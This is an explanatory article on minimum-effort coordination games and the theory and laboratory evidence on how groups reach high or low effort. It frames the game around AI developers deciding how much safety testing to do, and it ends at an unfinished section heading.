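# Minimum-effort games, verifiable commitments and AI developers' safety testing

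## The minimum-effort game

In a minimum-effort game, or weakest-link game, each player pays for their own effort and earns a reward that depends on the lowest effort anyone in the group makes. Economists use it to model joint work whose result is limited by the weakest contribution. *Communication, leadership and coordination failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2017) gives the examples of a report, which is complete only when its last section is in, and an aeroplane, which can leave only when the slowest ground crew has finished. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) describes an assembly line on which the slowest worker sets the speed for everyone. All the workers might prefer a fast line, but any one of them who speeds up alone wastes the effort.

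AI developers may face a similar choice over safety testing, the work of finding dangerous abilities or behaviour in a model before and during its use. Testing takes staff and time. If an accident with one company's model would hurt all the companies, careful testing by three of them does little good if a fourth is careless. Whether the industry has this structure is an empirical question.

### Payoffs and equilibria

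Each of n players chooses an effort x from the same set of levels, without seeing what the others choose. A player's payoff is

u = a + b·min(all efforts) − c·(own effort), with b > c > 0.

Here a is a fixed sum that each player receives regardless of effort. Each player gains the benefit b per unit of the group's minimum effort and pays the cost c per unit of their own effort. Effort is costly because c is positive, but it is worthwhile if everyone else makes it too, because b exceeds c.

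A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose that everyone chooses the same effort level k. A player who goes one unit higher loses c, because the extra effort does not raise the minimum. A player who goes one unit lower saves c but also lowers the minimum and forgoes b, for a net loss of b − c. Neither change benefits the player, whatever k is, so every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium. Unless players randomise, unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone above the lowest effort could drop to it and save c per unit without lowering the minimum.

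The ranking follows from the same formula. When all players choose k, the minimum and each player's own effort both equal k, so everyone earns a + (b − c)k. This payoff is the same for every player and rises with k. The players therefore rank the equilibria in the same order and have nothing to bargain over. The best equilibrium for all of them is the one where everyone chooses the highest effort, which game theorists call the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

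A player who knew the others' efforts would match the lowest of them. This matching rule is central to the treatment of weakest-link games in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), and it explains why the game has so many equilibria. In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) traced such multiplicity to strategic complementarity, which means that a player's best effort rises when others put in more. They showed that several symmetric equilibria can exist only if the best reply somewhere rises at least one for one with the others' effort. If one player's effort also benefits the rest, the higher equilibria are better for all. Their proofs assume smooth payoffs, which a minimum does not have, but they treat the minimum as an example with the same outcome. In the minimum-effort game, the best reply rises exactly one for one with the lowest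 effort among the others, so players have reason to choose whatever level they expect of each other.

### Four developers

Imagine four AI developers, each of which chooses a testing effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. Each earns

u = 200 + 6·min(all four efforts) − 5·(own effort).

The developers are an illustration, and nobody has estimated these numbers for real companies. Brandts and Cooper introduced the payoffs for a laboratory game in which four students act as the "employees" of a firm. Each employee divides a forty-hour week between two activities, one of which stands for hard work. Each hour of hard work costs the employee 5. Everyone receives a flat wage of 200, plus a bonus of 6 for every hour of hard work done by the employee who does the least. Brandts and Cooper chose 6, the lowest whole-number bonus at which working hard can make sense, because they wanted most groups to do badly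 at first so that they could study recovery. The example is therefore a harsh version of the minimum-effort game.

The table lists one developer's payoff by its own effort (rows) and the lowest effort among the other three (columns). The payoff stays the same along each row to the right of the diagonal, because the developer's own effort is then the group's minimum.

| Own effort | Others' lowest: 0 | Others' lowest: 10 | Others' lowest: 20 | Others' lowest: 30 | Others' lowest: 40 |
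|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 150 | 210 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 20 | 100 | 160 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| 30 | 50 | 110 | 170 | 230 | 230 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 180 | 240 |

Each developer earns 240 if all four choose 40 (bottom right) and 200 if all choose 0 (top left). A developer that chooses 40 earns nothing if any other chooses 0 (bottom left). The five equilibria lie along the diagonal, and moving from one to the next higher one earns each developer only 10 more.

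Compared with the safe payoff of 200, a developer that goes to 40 could gain 40 or lose 200. How confident it must be that the other three will do the same for the risk to be worth taking depends on the ratio of c to b, which is 5/6 here.

A developer that tests less than the others also harms them far more than it harms itself. If all four start at 40 and one drops to 0, that developer's payoff falls by 40 and each of the other three loses 240. The four together then earn 200, compared with 960 when all test at 40 and 800 when none of them tests. The total is lower than when nobody tests because the other three's testing reduces their own payoffs without raising the minimum above zero.

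Other studies use the same form of the game with different numbers. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses it to test agents built on language models, with efforts from 0 to 5, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2. Any effort level chosen by all players is again an equilibrium, and if they all choose 5, each earns 5. The benefit is 1.5 times the cost, compared with 1.2 times in the four-developer example, so high effort is less risky.

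### Mistrust and temptation

The best-known model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better with low effort whatever the others do. The four developers would be in one if their reward depended on the average effort instead of the minimum. With the 200, the 6 and the 5 unchanged, an extra unit of testing by one developer would raise the average by a quarter of a unit. That developer would gain 1.5 from the higher average and lose 5 from the extra testing. Each developer would therefore always do better by testing less, although all four would prefer everyone at 40 to everyone at 0.

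| One developer's situation | Reward on the minimum | Reward on the average |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 40 | 240 | 240 |
| All four at 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Own effort 0, the others at 40 | 200 | 380 |
| Own effort 40, the others at 0 | 0 | 60 |

The two games differ in the third row. Under the average rule, a developer that shirks while the others work earns 380, more than it could get in any other way, so a guarantee that the others will test thoroughly gives it no reason to do the same. Only a penalty or some other change in the payoffs would. Under the minimum rule, the same developer earns 200 by shirking and 240 by joining in. It wants to match the others once it is sure of them, and mistrust is the obstacle. Credible information about the others can therefore be enough to change its choice, even if the payoffs stay the same.

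Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with a game between two hunters. Each can catch a hare alone, worth 3, or try for a deer, worth 4 if the other hunter does the same and nothing otherwise. A hunter who thought the other equally likely to do either would expect 2 from the deer and so would choose the hare. Rational hunters have to weigh mutual benefit against personal risk, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the conflict is between what is rational for each player and what is good for both.

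The same two players can be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how far ahead they look. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection 2, defecting against a cooperator 4 and cooperating against a defector 1. He then adds a 60% chance of another round after each one. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, and always defect after that, can each expect 7.5 in total. Someone who always defects can expect 7 against such a conditional cooperator and 5 against another constant defector, while a conditional cooperator can expect 4 against a constant defector. Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, as in a stag hunt. In this example, the chance of another round must be at least 50% for the game to change in this way. Skyrms concludes that repetition replaces a problem of temptation with one of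 trust, without solving the problem of cooperation. Companies that deal with one another for years may face this problem of trust even where a single round would tempt them to cheat.

### Origins

With only two effort levels, the minimum-effort game is a stag hunt, however many players there are. The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which a hunting party can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, but a man who sees a hare pass leaves to chase it. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

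Two economists gave the idea its modern form in 1983. Jack Hirshleifer studied public goods whose supply equals the smallest contribution, whereas the usual theory added contributions together. The standard example is a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of dyke along their own land, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. He argued that people fall less far short of the ideal supply under this weakest-link rule than when contributions are added, which fits the absence of any temptation to contribute less than others do. Bryant (1983), in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*, applied the minimum to a whole economy. In the version that Cooper and John describe, output per head equals the lowest input anyone supplies. Any input level up to the efficient one is an equilibrium if everyone supplies it, so the economy can get stuck at low output even though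 everyone would prefer more. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, tested the game in the laboratory, and most later experiments build on theirs.

### Uncertainty, failure and promises

Each of the four developers knows the rules and the whole payoff table, but not what the other developers will do. This uncertainty about other players' choices is called strategic uncertainty. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes the subjects of coordination experiments as "uncertain only about each other's strategy choices".

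A player who wants protection against that uncertainty can take the secure choice, the one with the best worst-case payoff. For the developers, the worst case is always that someone else chooses 0. The first column of the payoff table shows that a developer's payoff in this case falls from 200 at effort 0 to 0 at effort 40, so the secure choice is the lowest effort. Dong and colleagues refer to its "insurance value", which conflicts with the higher payoff that everyone could get if they all chose the highest effort.

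Coordination failure occurs when a group settles on an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another available one, as when all four developers stay at 0. According to Dong and colleagues, Van Huyck and colleagues used the term only for this case, not for groups whose members choose different efforts and so reach no equilibrium. The distinction matters because at least one member of a mismatched group has an obvious reason to change effort, while no member of a group at 0 can gain by changing alone.

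A coordination device is anything that helps players reach a particular equilibrium by changing what they expect of one another. It may be a date, a precedent or a public event. Brandts and Cooper interpret even a higher bonus as a coordination device, because they think it works mainly through each employee knowing that the others have received it too.

Players can also try to change each other's expectations by talking. Cheap talk is an announcement that does not directly affect payoffs or bind the speaker. If a developer says "we will test at 40" but remains free to choose 0, the statement is cheap talk, even if it is sincere. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that is difficult or impossible to undo. A player can commit by acting first where the others can see it, or by signing a contract. Law can provide similar assurance from outside; *The Backfiring Effect of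 Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes regulation as a way to assure each player that the other will stick to a stated strategy. A conditional commitment ties a player's effort to what the others do, for example by promising to match the lowest effort among them.

A verifiable commitment is a public commitment whose fulfilment others can check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that are "ex post verifiable". The other players or an outside observer can confirm that a player kept such a commitment by observing how the game went. Courts or the fear of a damaged reputation can then enforce it, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider this kind of verifiability close to necessary for any outside enforcement. In a minimum-effort game, the timing of the check also matters. A developer that has already put in an effort of 40 cannot recover it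 after learning that another developer stopped at 0, so a later check protects the first developer only if the prospect of being found out changes what the other does beforehand.

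## How beliefs, costs and group size determine effort

Every common effort level is an equilibrium of the minimum-effort game, so the level a group reaches depends on what the players expect of one another. The cost of effort and the size of the group determine how confident a player must be in each of the others before high effort makes sense.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the four developers can choose only between testing at 0 and testing at 40. A developer that tests at 0 earns 200 for certain. One that tests at 40 spends the whole 200 on testing and earns the bonus of 240 only if the other three also test at 40. If q is the probability that all three do, its expected payoff is 240q. Testing at 40 is therefore at least as good as testing at 0 if q is at least 200/240, or about 0.833.

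In general, each unit of high effort costs c for certain and brings in b with probability q, so high effort is worthwhile if bq ≥ c, or q ≥ c/b. The ratio c/b is the break-even probability, and it doesn't depend on the fixed sum a. With more than two effort levels, the same rule applies to each step. Going from 20 to 30 costs a developer 50 and brings in 60 if the others' lowest effort is at least 30, so the step is worth taking only if the developer thinks the probability of that is at least 5/6. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general concept, p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy in it is a best response whenever they assign probability at least p to the others playing their equilibrium strategies.

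It is harder to be confident about a whole group than about any one member. If a developer thinks that each of the n − 1 others will choose high effort with probability p, independently of the rest, then q = p^(n−1), and the rule becomes

p ≥ (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

When c/b is 5/6, a player needs a confidence of 0.833 in the other member of a pair, 0.941 in each other member of a group of four and 0.980 in each other member of a group of ten. When c/b is 1/2, these figures fall to 0.5, 0.794 and 0.926, but they still rise with group size.

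The formula gives a threshold for choosing high effort, not a prediction of how often players will choose it. If every player chose high effort with exactly the break-even probability, all of them would be indifferent between the two levels, so their random choices would form an equilibrium. But Goeree and Holt (2005) point out in *An experimental study of costly coordination* that such equilibria have the perverse property that players choose high effort more often when it costs more.

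It matters a great deal whether the other developers choose independently. Suppose a developer considers each of the others 90% likely to test at 40. If their choices are independent, the chance that all three do so is 73%, which is too low. If all three will follow the same cue, such as a regulator's request that they will either all heed or all ignore, the chance is 90%, which is high enough, and the size of the group makes no difference. An event that links the others' choices can therefore help even if it makes none of them individually more likely to test at 40.

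### What one certain player changes

If some of the other three developers are certain to test at 40, the developer needs to worry only about the rest. The table shows how confident it must be that each of them will test at 40, and what it can expect to earn from testing at 40 if that confidence is 0.9. Testing at 0 still earns 200.

| Others certain to test at 40 | Confidence needed in each of the rest | Expected payoff from 40 at a confidence of 0.9 |
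|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 175 |
| One | 0.913 | 194 |
| Two | 0.833 | 216 |
| Three | None needed | 240 |

A commitment leaves the payoffs unchanged but makes other developers' high effort less likely to be wasted. One commitment lowers the confidence a developer needs in each uncommitted developer from 0.941 to 0.913, which is not enough to change the choice of a developer whose confidence is 0.9. A second commitment lowers it to 0.833, and that developer switches to high effort. If all three others are certain to choose high effort, high effort is the best reply.

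These figures may understate the effect of a commitment because they hold the developer's confidence in the uncommitted players fixed. Those players have seen the same commitment, so they also need less confidence in the others to justify high effort. A developer that realises this has some reason to be more confident in them. However, the figures also assume that commitments are certain to be kept, and a commitment that a player might break has a smaller effect.

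### Risk dominance

The break-even rule gives the confidence players need, but doesn't predict how confident they will be. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to compare equilibria by their riskiness, which they called risk dominance. For two developers, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a developer loses more by deviating alone. A developer loses 200 by moving alone from 0 to 40, but only 40 by dropping alone from 40 to 0, so the low equilibrium is risk dominant.

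In general, these losses are c and b − c per unit of effort. Low effort is therefore risk dominant in a pair when c/b is above 1/2, and high effort is risk dominant when c/b is below 1/2. A player who thought the other equally likely to choose either level would choose by the same rule. For Skyrms's hunters the ratio is 3/4, so hunting hare is risk dominant.

For more than two players, game theorists have not agreed on how to extend the idea. One candidate is the potential of the game.

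### The potential

A potential function is a single formula that keeps track of every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes their own effort and the others stay put, the formula changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is

V = b·min(all efforts) − c·(sum of all efforts).

If one developer raises its effort, its payoff changes by b times any rise in the minimum, minus c times the rise in its own effort. V changes by the same amount, because the other developers' costs do not change.

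When all n players choose the same effort k, the potential V equals (b − nc)k. This is largest at the highest effort if n is less than b/c, and at the lowest effort if n is greater than b/c. The running example has n = 4 and b/c = 1.2, so V is −14k, which is 0 when nobody tests and −560 when everyone tests at 40. V would be largest at the lowest effort even with only two developers. With four, it would be largest at the highest effort only if the bonus exceeded 20 per unit, against a cost of 5. With two players, n < b/c is equivalent to c/b < 1/2, which is the condition for risk dominance.

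The players' total payoff and V both subtract everyone's costs, but the total payoff includes the benefit once for each player, whereas V includes it only once. V can therefore rank the equilibria in the opposite order from the one all the players prefer, so it does not measure how well off the group is.

A player who is certain to choose the highest effort can be left out of the calculation, because their cost is fixed and they never lower the minimum. If m of the n players are certain to do so, the potential favours high effort among the rest when n − m < b/c. With a bonus of 6, three of the four developers must be certain to choose high effort, and the fourth would then choose it anyway. With a bonus of 12, two are enough.

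No player is trying to maximise V, so predicting that players will reach its maximum needs a further argument. The assumption that players choose best replies is not enough, because players who always move to their best reply stop at the first common effort level they reach, even if V is larger at another level.

The argument assumes that players make errors. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, model players who adjust their efforts towards higher expected payoffs but are also subject to random shocks. The process is stable in every game that has a potential. Goeree and Holt explain that its stable resting points maximise the "stochastic potential", which is the expected value of the potential, V, plus a term that increases as choices become more spread out and is weighted by the size of the errors. As the errors shrink, that term disappears,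 leaving only V.

An evolutionary model gives the same cutoff for two players. In Li, Cong and Wang (2018), *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, individuals choose efforts between 0 and 1 and reproduce faster if they earn more, but some offspring adopt a random effort instead of their parent's. With a benefit per unit of 1, if selection is weak and these mutations are rare, the most common effort is 1 when the cost is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. If mutations are frequent, the most common effort approaches one minus the cost. Nobody in this model forms beliefs or reasons about others, so the cutoff does not seem to depend on a particular psychology, though it does depend on mistakes of some kind.

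These results support using the potential, V, to predict where a group ends up after many rounds of error-prone adjustment. They are much weaker evidence about a group that plays only once or starts from a strong precedent. V also depends only on payoffs, so an announcement that doesn't change payoffs leaves it unchanged. Anyone relying on V alone would have to conclude that such announcements never affect effort.

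### Effort when players make errors

A small rise in cost past b/n also moves the potential's maximum from the highest effort to the lowest, and real groups are unlikely to change so abruptly. *Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) avoids this jump by keeping the errors in the model. Its players follow a logit rule, choosing efforts with higher expected payoffs more often, but not always. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) calls such a player a "better responder" rather than a best responder. In a logit equilibrium, the players' expectations match the error-prone choices the rule produces.

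For two players, with b = 1 and effort e on a continuous scale, the equilibrium satisfies

μf′(e) = f(e)(1 − F(e) − c).

F(e) is the probability that a player chooses e or less. The density f(e) shows how common efforts near e are, and f′(e) is its slope. Slightly more effort than e raises the minimum only if the other player is above e, which has probability 1 − F(e), but it always costs c. The expected gain from a little more effort is therefore 1 − F(e) − c, as in the break-even rule. The density rises with effort where this gain is positive and falls where it is negative. The factor f(e) appears because the logit rule makes the density proportional to the exponential of the expected payoff divided by μ, so payoffs determine the density's proportional change, f′(e)/f(e). The errors are measured by μ. Players choose almost at random when μ is very large, and nearly all of them choose efforts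 close to the maximum of V when it is close to zero.

The most common effort is the one at which the gain is zero, and a share c of all choices lies above it. The density therefore rises through the lowest three quarters of choices when c is 1/4, but only through the lowest quarter when c is 3/4.

The Nash equilibria are the same at both costs, because they require only that c be below 1, but the losses from mistakes differ. A player who overshoots the other's effort loses c per unit, and one who undershoots loses 1 − c. As c rises, undershooting loses less and overshooting loses more, so players who sometimes err undershoot more often. The other player is then less likely to match any extra effort, which lowers effort further. Anderson and colleagues proved that the equation has exactly one solution, and that a higher cost shifts the whole distribution of efforts downwards.

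Goeree and Holt calculate predictions for efforts between 110 and 170, with μ at 7.4, which they estimated from laboratory choices. The predicted average effort is 154 when c is 1/4 and 126 when c is 3/4. Without errors, the potential would give 170 and 110.

With more than two players, extra effort counts only if all the others choose more than e, so (1 − F(e))^(n−1) replaces 1 − F(e). At a cost of 1/2, the predicted average effort is 140, the midpoint, for a pair and 129 for a group of three. If the four developers could choose any effort between 0 and 40, the most common choice would be near the bottom of the distribution, with 94.1% of choices above it, the same percentage as the break-even figure for four players.

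Like the potential, the logit rule includes only payoffs and errors. Kovach and Tserenjigmid argue that people choose some actions more often than payoffs explain, for instance because the actions stand out or leave little room for regret. Their model adds a fixed bonus to the value of these focal actions. They apply it to other games, but it suggests that a mere announcement could affect choices in the minimum-effort game by making an effort level stand out.

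### How large groups slide

The logit equilibrium is the same whether a group starts out trusting or suspicious. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that some of their groups faced the same cost but ended at different effort levels, and that an equilibrium model does not capture such effects of history. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, instead follows a group from round to round.

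In his account, players start with different beliefs because they cannot tell from the rules which equilibrium to expect. Their first efforts vary, and the most cautious player sets the first minimum. Everyone then sees that minimum and adjusts. In a large group, a player can ignore the chance that their own effort decides the minimum. Players above the minimum therefore tend to lower their effort towards it, and players already at it tend to stay there.

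If that were all, the group would settle at its first minimum. But players draw slightly different lessons from the same history, and some of those above the minimum drop below it. Suppose that L players are above the minimum and that each has a probability z of doing this, independently of the others. The probability that the minimum falls in the next round is

1 − (1 − z)^L.

With 14 players above the minimum, this probability is 13% if z is 0.01, 51% if z is 0.05 and 77% if z is 0.10. With three such players, it is only 14% if z is 0.05. The minimum is much less likely to rise, because every player at the minimum has to increase their effort and no one above it can drop to the old minimum or lower. In a large group this almost never happens, so when the minimum changes, it almost always falls.

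The minimum stops falling once players agree closely enough on what to expect. Shared experience makes their beliefs more precise, and z shrinks from round to round. The final effort level therefore depends on how quickly uncertainty fades compared with how quickly it lowers the minimum. Crawford chose the values of z for illustration, but one of them, 0.08, gives a 69% chance of a fall. In van Huyck and colleagues' first large-group games, the minimum also fell 69% of the time when it could still fall.

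Pairs behave differently because a player at the minimum knows that they may be the only one there, so they have a reason to try a higher effort. In a population that keeps forming new pairs, these increases roughly balance the reductions by players whose effort was above their partner's. Large groups also avoid the decline in effort if the reward depends on the median effort, since errors above and below the median tend to cancel.

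Leaving a high-effort equilibrium costs a developer money, so it is unclear why any developer would do it. In a biological version of the game, a developer could drop from 40 to 0 by accident. It would lose money but still end up ahead of the others, and if developers imitate whoever is most successful, its low effort would spread. People do not change strategy by accident in this way, so Crawford instead attributes their voluntary choices to beliefs they do not choose. A developer that comes to doubt the others lowers its effort to protect itself, which then gives the others reason for doubt.

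*Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1995) formally models how players learn in such games, with the aim of explaining why experimental results varied with the payoff rule and group size. The effect of cost is harder to explain this way. Matching the observed minimum is the best reply at any cost below b, so a theory based on this adjustment must include something else, such as errors that respond to payoffs, to explain why players choose lower effort when effort costs more.

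### Small doubts about payoffs

A third approach assumes that players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, and needs neither errors in choice nor repeated play. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies games in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a small error. Suppose that each of the four developers has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of c/b and chooses between 0 and 40. Testing would never be worthwhile if the ratio were above 1, and would always be worthwhile if it were below 0, meaning that testing brought a developer a net benefit whatever the others did. A developer with an estimate just below 1 knows that another's may well be above 1, so it avoids testing too. Repeating this reasoning from both ends leaves a single cutoff, below which developers test. A developer whose estimate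 is exactly at the cutoff has no reason to think that it ranks higher or lower than the others'. The chance that all three others have lower estimates is therefore one in four, so the cutoff is a ratio of 1/4, or 1/n for n players. Maximising the potential gives the same condition. For two players, the condition is risk dominance, which Carlsson and van Damme proved determines the selected equilibrium in games with two players and two actions as the observation errors vanish. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) extended the approach to n players, and *Group size as selection device* (2026) describes a later extension to a continuum of players and more than two actions. However, van Damme and Carlsson warn that other forms of payoff uncertainty may lead to very different selections.

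### The case for the payoff-dominant equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten invented risk dominance, but their theory gives priority to the payoff-dominant equilibrium wherever there is one, so they would have predicted the highest effort. Van Damme and Carlsson set out the usual defence, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The players know that they would agree on the best equilibrium if they could meet, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without meeting. This argument is no weaker when the group is larger or effort costs more.

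Van Damme and Carlsson object that the defence comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person. Each player has to choose alone, and needs a reason to expect the others to do their part. Their test is a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but you would need to be 90% sure that the other person would accept. They believe that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

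Crawford is more sympathetic to the payoff-dominant choice, which he calls "obviously the 'correct' coordinating principle" in these games. But he argues that a player who acts on it must believe that all the others will find it obvious and trust everyone else to do the same. He thinks most people consider that a good bet in a small group and a bad one in a large group. In the experiments he reviews, Harsanyi and Selten's theory predicted the most common first choice fairly well, but it was wrong about the group's first minimum or median in most treatments. This is consistent with many players seeing the attraction of the best equilibrium while a few doubt that everyone will act on it, and a few are enough to lower the group's minimum.

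If Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not give priority to payoff dominance, it uses risk dominance, which they define for any number of players. In their definition, an outside observer who knows only that the group will reach one of the two equilibria predicts that each player will choose high effort with probability 1 − c/b. High effort is risk dominant if it is the best reply to that prediction. For the four developers, the predicted probability is 1/6, so the chance that all three others test at 40 is 1 in 216. Werner Güth proposed a simpler rule, in which each player treats all the others as making the same choice. Group size then has no effect, which van Damme and Carlsson find counterintuitive.

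The table gives the highest ratio of c to b at which each rule selects high effort when there are two effort levels.

| Rule | 2 players | 4 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Güth's rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Potential, or the global game above | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

At the developers' ratio of 0.83, every rule except payoff dominance selects the lowest effort, even with only two developers. The other rules disagree only when the ratio is much lower. For example, with four developers and a ratio of 0.3, Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects a testing effort of 40 for all of them, while the potential selects 0.

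## What groups do without a coordination device

In a laboratory, economists can fix the cost and benefit of effort and the number of players, forbid the players to talk, and record which equilibrium they reach. Large groups nearly always end up at or near the lowest effort when effort is costly. Small groups do much better, particularly if effort costs little or the same people keep playing together.

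### Large groups

Van Huyck and colleagues worked with groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. According to Crawford, who gives a detailed account of the experiment, each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and knew the whole payoff table. In dollars, a student's payoff in each round was

u = 0.60 + 0.20·min(all efforts) − 0.10·(own effort).

Everyone earned $1.30 in a round if all chose 7, and $0.70 if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. The same group played ten rounds, and after each one the experimenters normally announced only the group's minimum. Earnings in a typical two-hour session could range from about $6 to $35, so the students had good reason to take the game seriously.

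The ratio of cost to benefit was 1/2, much lower than the four developers' 5/6. But with 15 players, each still needed to be about 95% confident that each of the other 14 would choose high effort before doing so made sense. Efforts varied widely in the first round and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1, which was the most common choice in every group.

The experimenters next cut the cost of effort to zero for five rounds, so a student could not lose by choosing 7, whatever the others did. In the first round 84% chose it, and by the fifth 96% did. Since most students chose high effort as soon as it carried no risk, the earlier collapse probably did not come from misreading the table or not caring about the money. Even at 96%, a large group could often fall short, because if each of 15 players independently had a 4% chance of choosing less than 7, all of them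 would choose 7 only 54% of the time.

When the experimenters restored the original cost, effort collapsed again, and faster: within five rounds 84% of the students chose 1. Goeree and Holt, summarizing the experiment, put the share choosing the lowest effort in the last round at over three-quarters, which lies between Crawford's figures for the two costly games. The rounds of free effort evidently did little to build trust. The students had learned that others would choose 7 when it cost nothing, which gave them little evidence of what the same people would do when it cost something.

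Other researchers have reproduced the collapse many times. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of coordination experiments, lists four teams who found it with the same payoff table and groups of 6 to 14, and several more who used similar tables. Most of these teams were testing a remedy and ran the plain game for comparison.

### Pairs and repeated partners

Some of the same students then played in pairs (and in one case as a group of three) at the original cost. When partners stayed together, 90% of the students reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When everyone had a new partner in each round, efforts showed no clear trend.

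The fixed pairs' success is striking because these students had just watched effort collapse twice in a large group. The pairs always played last, so it is less clear how inexperienced pairs would have done.

Theories based only on payoffs cannot explain the difference between fixed and changing partners, since the payoffs were the same. For pairs, the potential is equal at every common effort level when the cost of effort is half the benefit, so the potential gives no reason to expect effort to rise or fall. Crawford adds that with changing partners, a player's best reply depends on the median effort in the whole population, so one very cautious player lowers others' effort much less than in a large group.

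Players who will meet again have a further reason to try high effort, because it may persuade their partner to do the same later. Clark and Sefton tested this with a stag hunt, in an experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe. In the first round, 60% of players with a fixed partner chose the risky option, compared with 30% of those with changing partners. Players had no experience of each other yet, so the difference must come from the prospect of playing the same person again. Persuasion was harder in van Huyck and colleagues' pairs, because the players learned only the pair's minimum. A player who had chosen 3 could not see whether the partner had chosen 3 or 7, and had to try a higher effort to find out.

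### The cost of effort

Goeree and Holt changed the cost of effort and kept everything else the same. They recruited 60 students at the University of Virginia for six ten-person sessions. In each of ten rounds, the students played in random pairs and chose any effort between 110 and 170. A student's payoff in cents was the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times the student's own effort, where c was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in the other three. To keep any effort from standing out as an obvious choice, Goeree and Holt avoided a range with a prominent round number such as 100 and gave no numerical examples in the instructions.

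At the low cost, two players earned 127.5 cents each if both chose 170 and 82.5 cents each if both chose 110. At the high cost, they earned 42.5 and 27.5 cents.

Average efforts started near the midpoint, 140, at both costs, but clearly differed between the two by the fifth round. The table gives the averages for the last three rounds alongside the logit prediction.

| Cost of effort | First session | Second session | Third session | All three | Logit prediction |
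|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151 | 166 | 159 | 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131 | 112 | 135 | 126 | 126 |

Every low-cost session ended above every high-cost session. If cost made no difference, that ordering would occur by chance one time in 20, the lowest probability this test can produce with six sessions. In the last three rounds, all individual choices at the low cost were above 140, and almost all at the high cost were below it.

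The close match with the logit prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goeree and Holt estimated the size of players' errors from these same choices. This gave the model some freedom to fit the data, although the same estimate had to fit both effort costs. The model also cannot explain why one high-cost session ended at 112 and another at 135. Goeree and Holt note that efforts in the session that ended at 112 were already more extreme in the early rounds, and presume that its players had become more pessimistic about one another.

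In two further sessions of 20 rounds, the averages did not tend to move towards 110 or 170 after the sixth or seventh round. This fits the logit model better than the plain potential.

The experiment with groups of three was a fairer test of the logit model, because Goeree and Holt made the predictions with the error estimate from the pairs. They ran two sessions of twelve students each, with new groups in every round. Average efforts began between 140 and 150 in both sessions. At an effort cost of 1/2, they fell close to the predicted 129. At a cost of 1/10, they rose to the maximum of 170 and stayed there after the seventh round, well above the predicted 154. The model correctly predicted the direction of change at both costs, but the level only at 1/2. These results are encouraging, but they rest on one session at each cost.

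Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, studied groups of four, the same size as in the developers' example. The groups stayed together for 15 rounds, chose efforts from 1 to 7 and learned only the group's minimum effort. The cost of effort was 5%, 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the benefit. Average effort in the last five rounds was 4.92 at the lowest cost and 1.06 at the highest.

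At the lowest effort cost, 5% of the benefit, a player in a group of four needs only 37% confidence in each of the others to make high effort worthwhile, yet average effort was well below 7. At costs of 5% and 50%, about 87% of choices in the last five rounds were best replies, but efforts varied widely. Some groups had probably settled at high effort and others at low effort, so a low effort cost seems to make success more likely but not certain.

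Myung and Romero also found that groups reached an equilibrium faster when effort cost more. Players above the minimum lose more when the cost is high, so they lower their effort sooner. Average payoffs fell over most of the cost range as the cost rose, but increased again at the very highest costs because groups wasted less effort while moving down to the equilibrium. A group that quickly settles on zero effort can therefore earn more than one that spends many rounds failing to coordinate on a higher level.

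Myung and Romero's 60 observations for each cost are not independent, because the four members of a group all respond to the same minimum. It is safer to count 15 groups at each cost, some of which shared members from earlier parts of the session.

### Groups that grow

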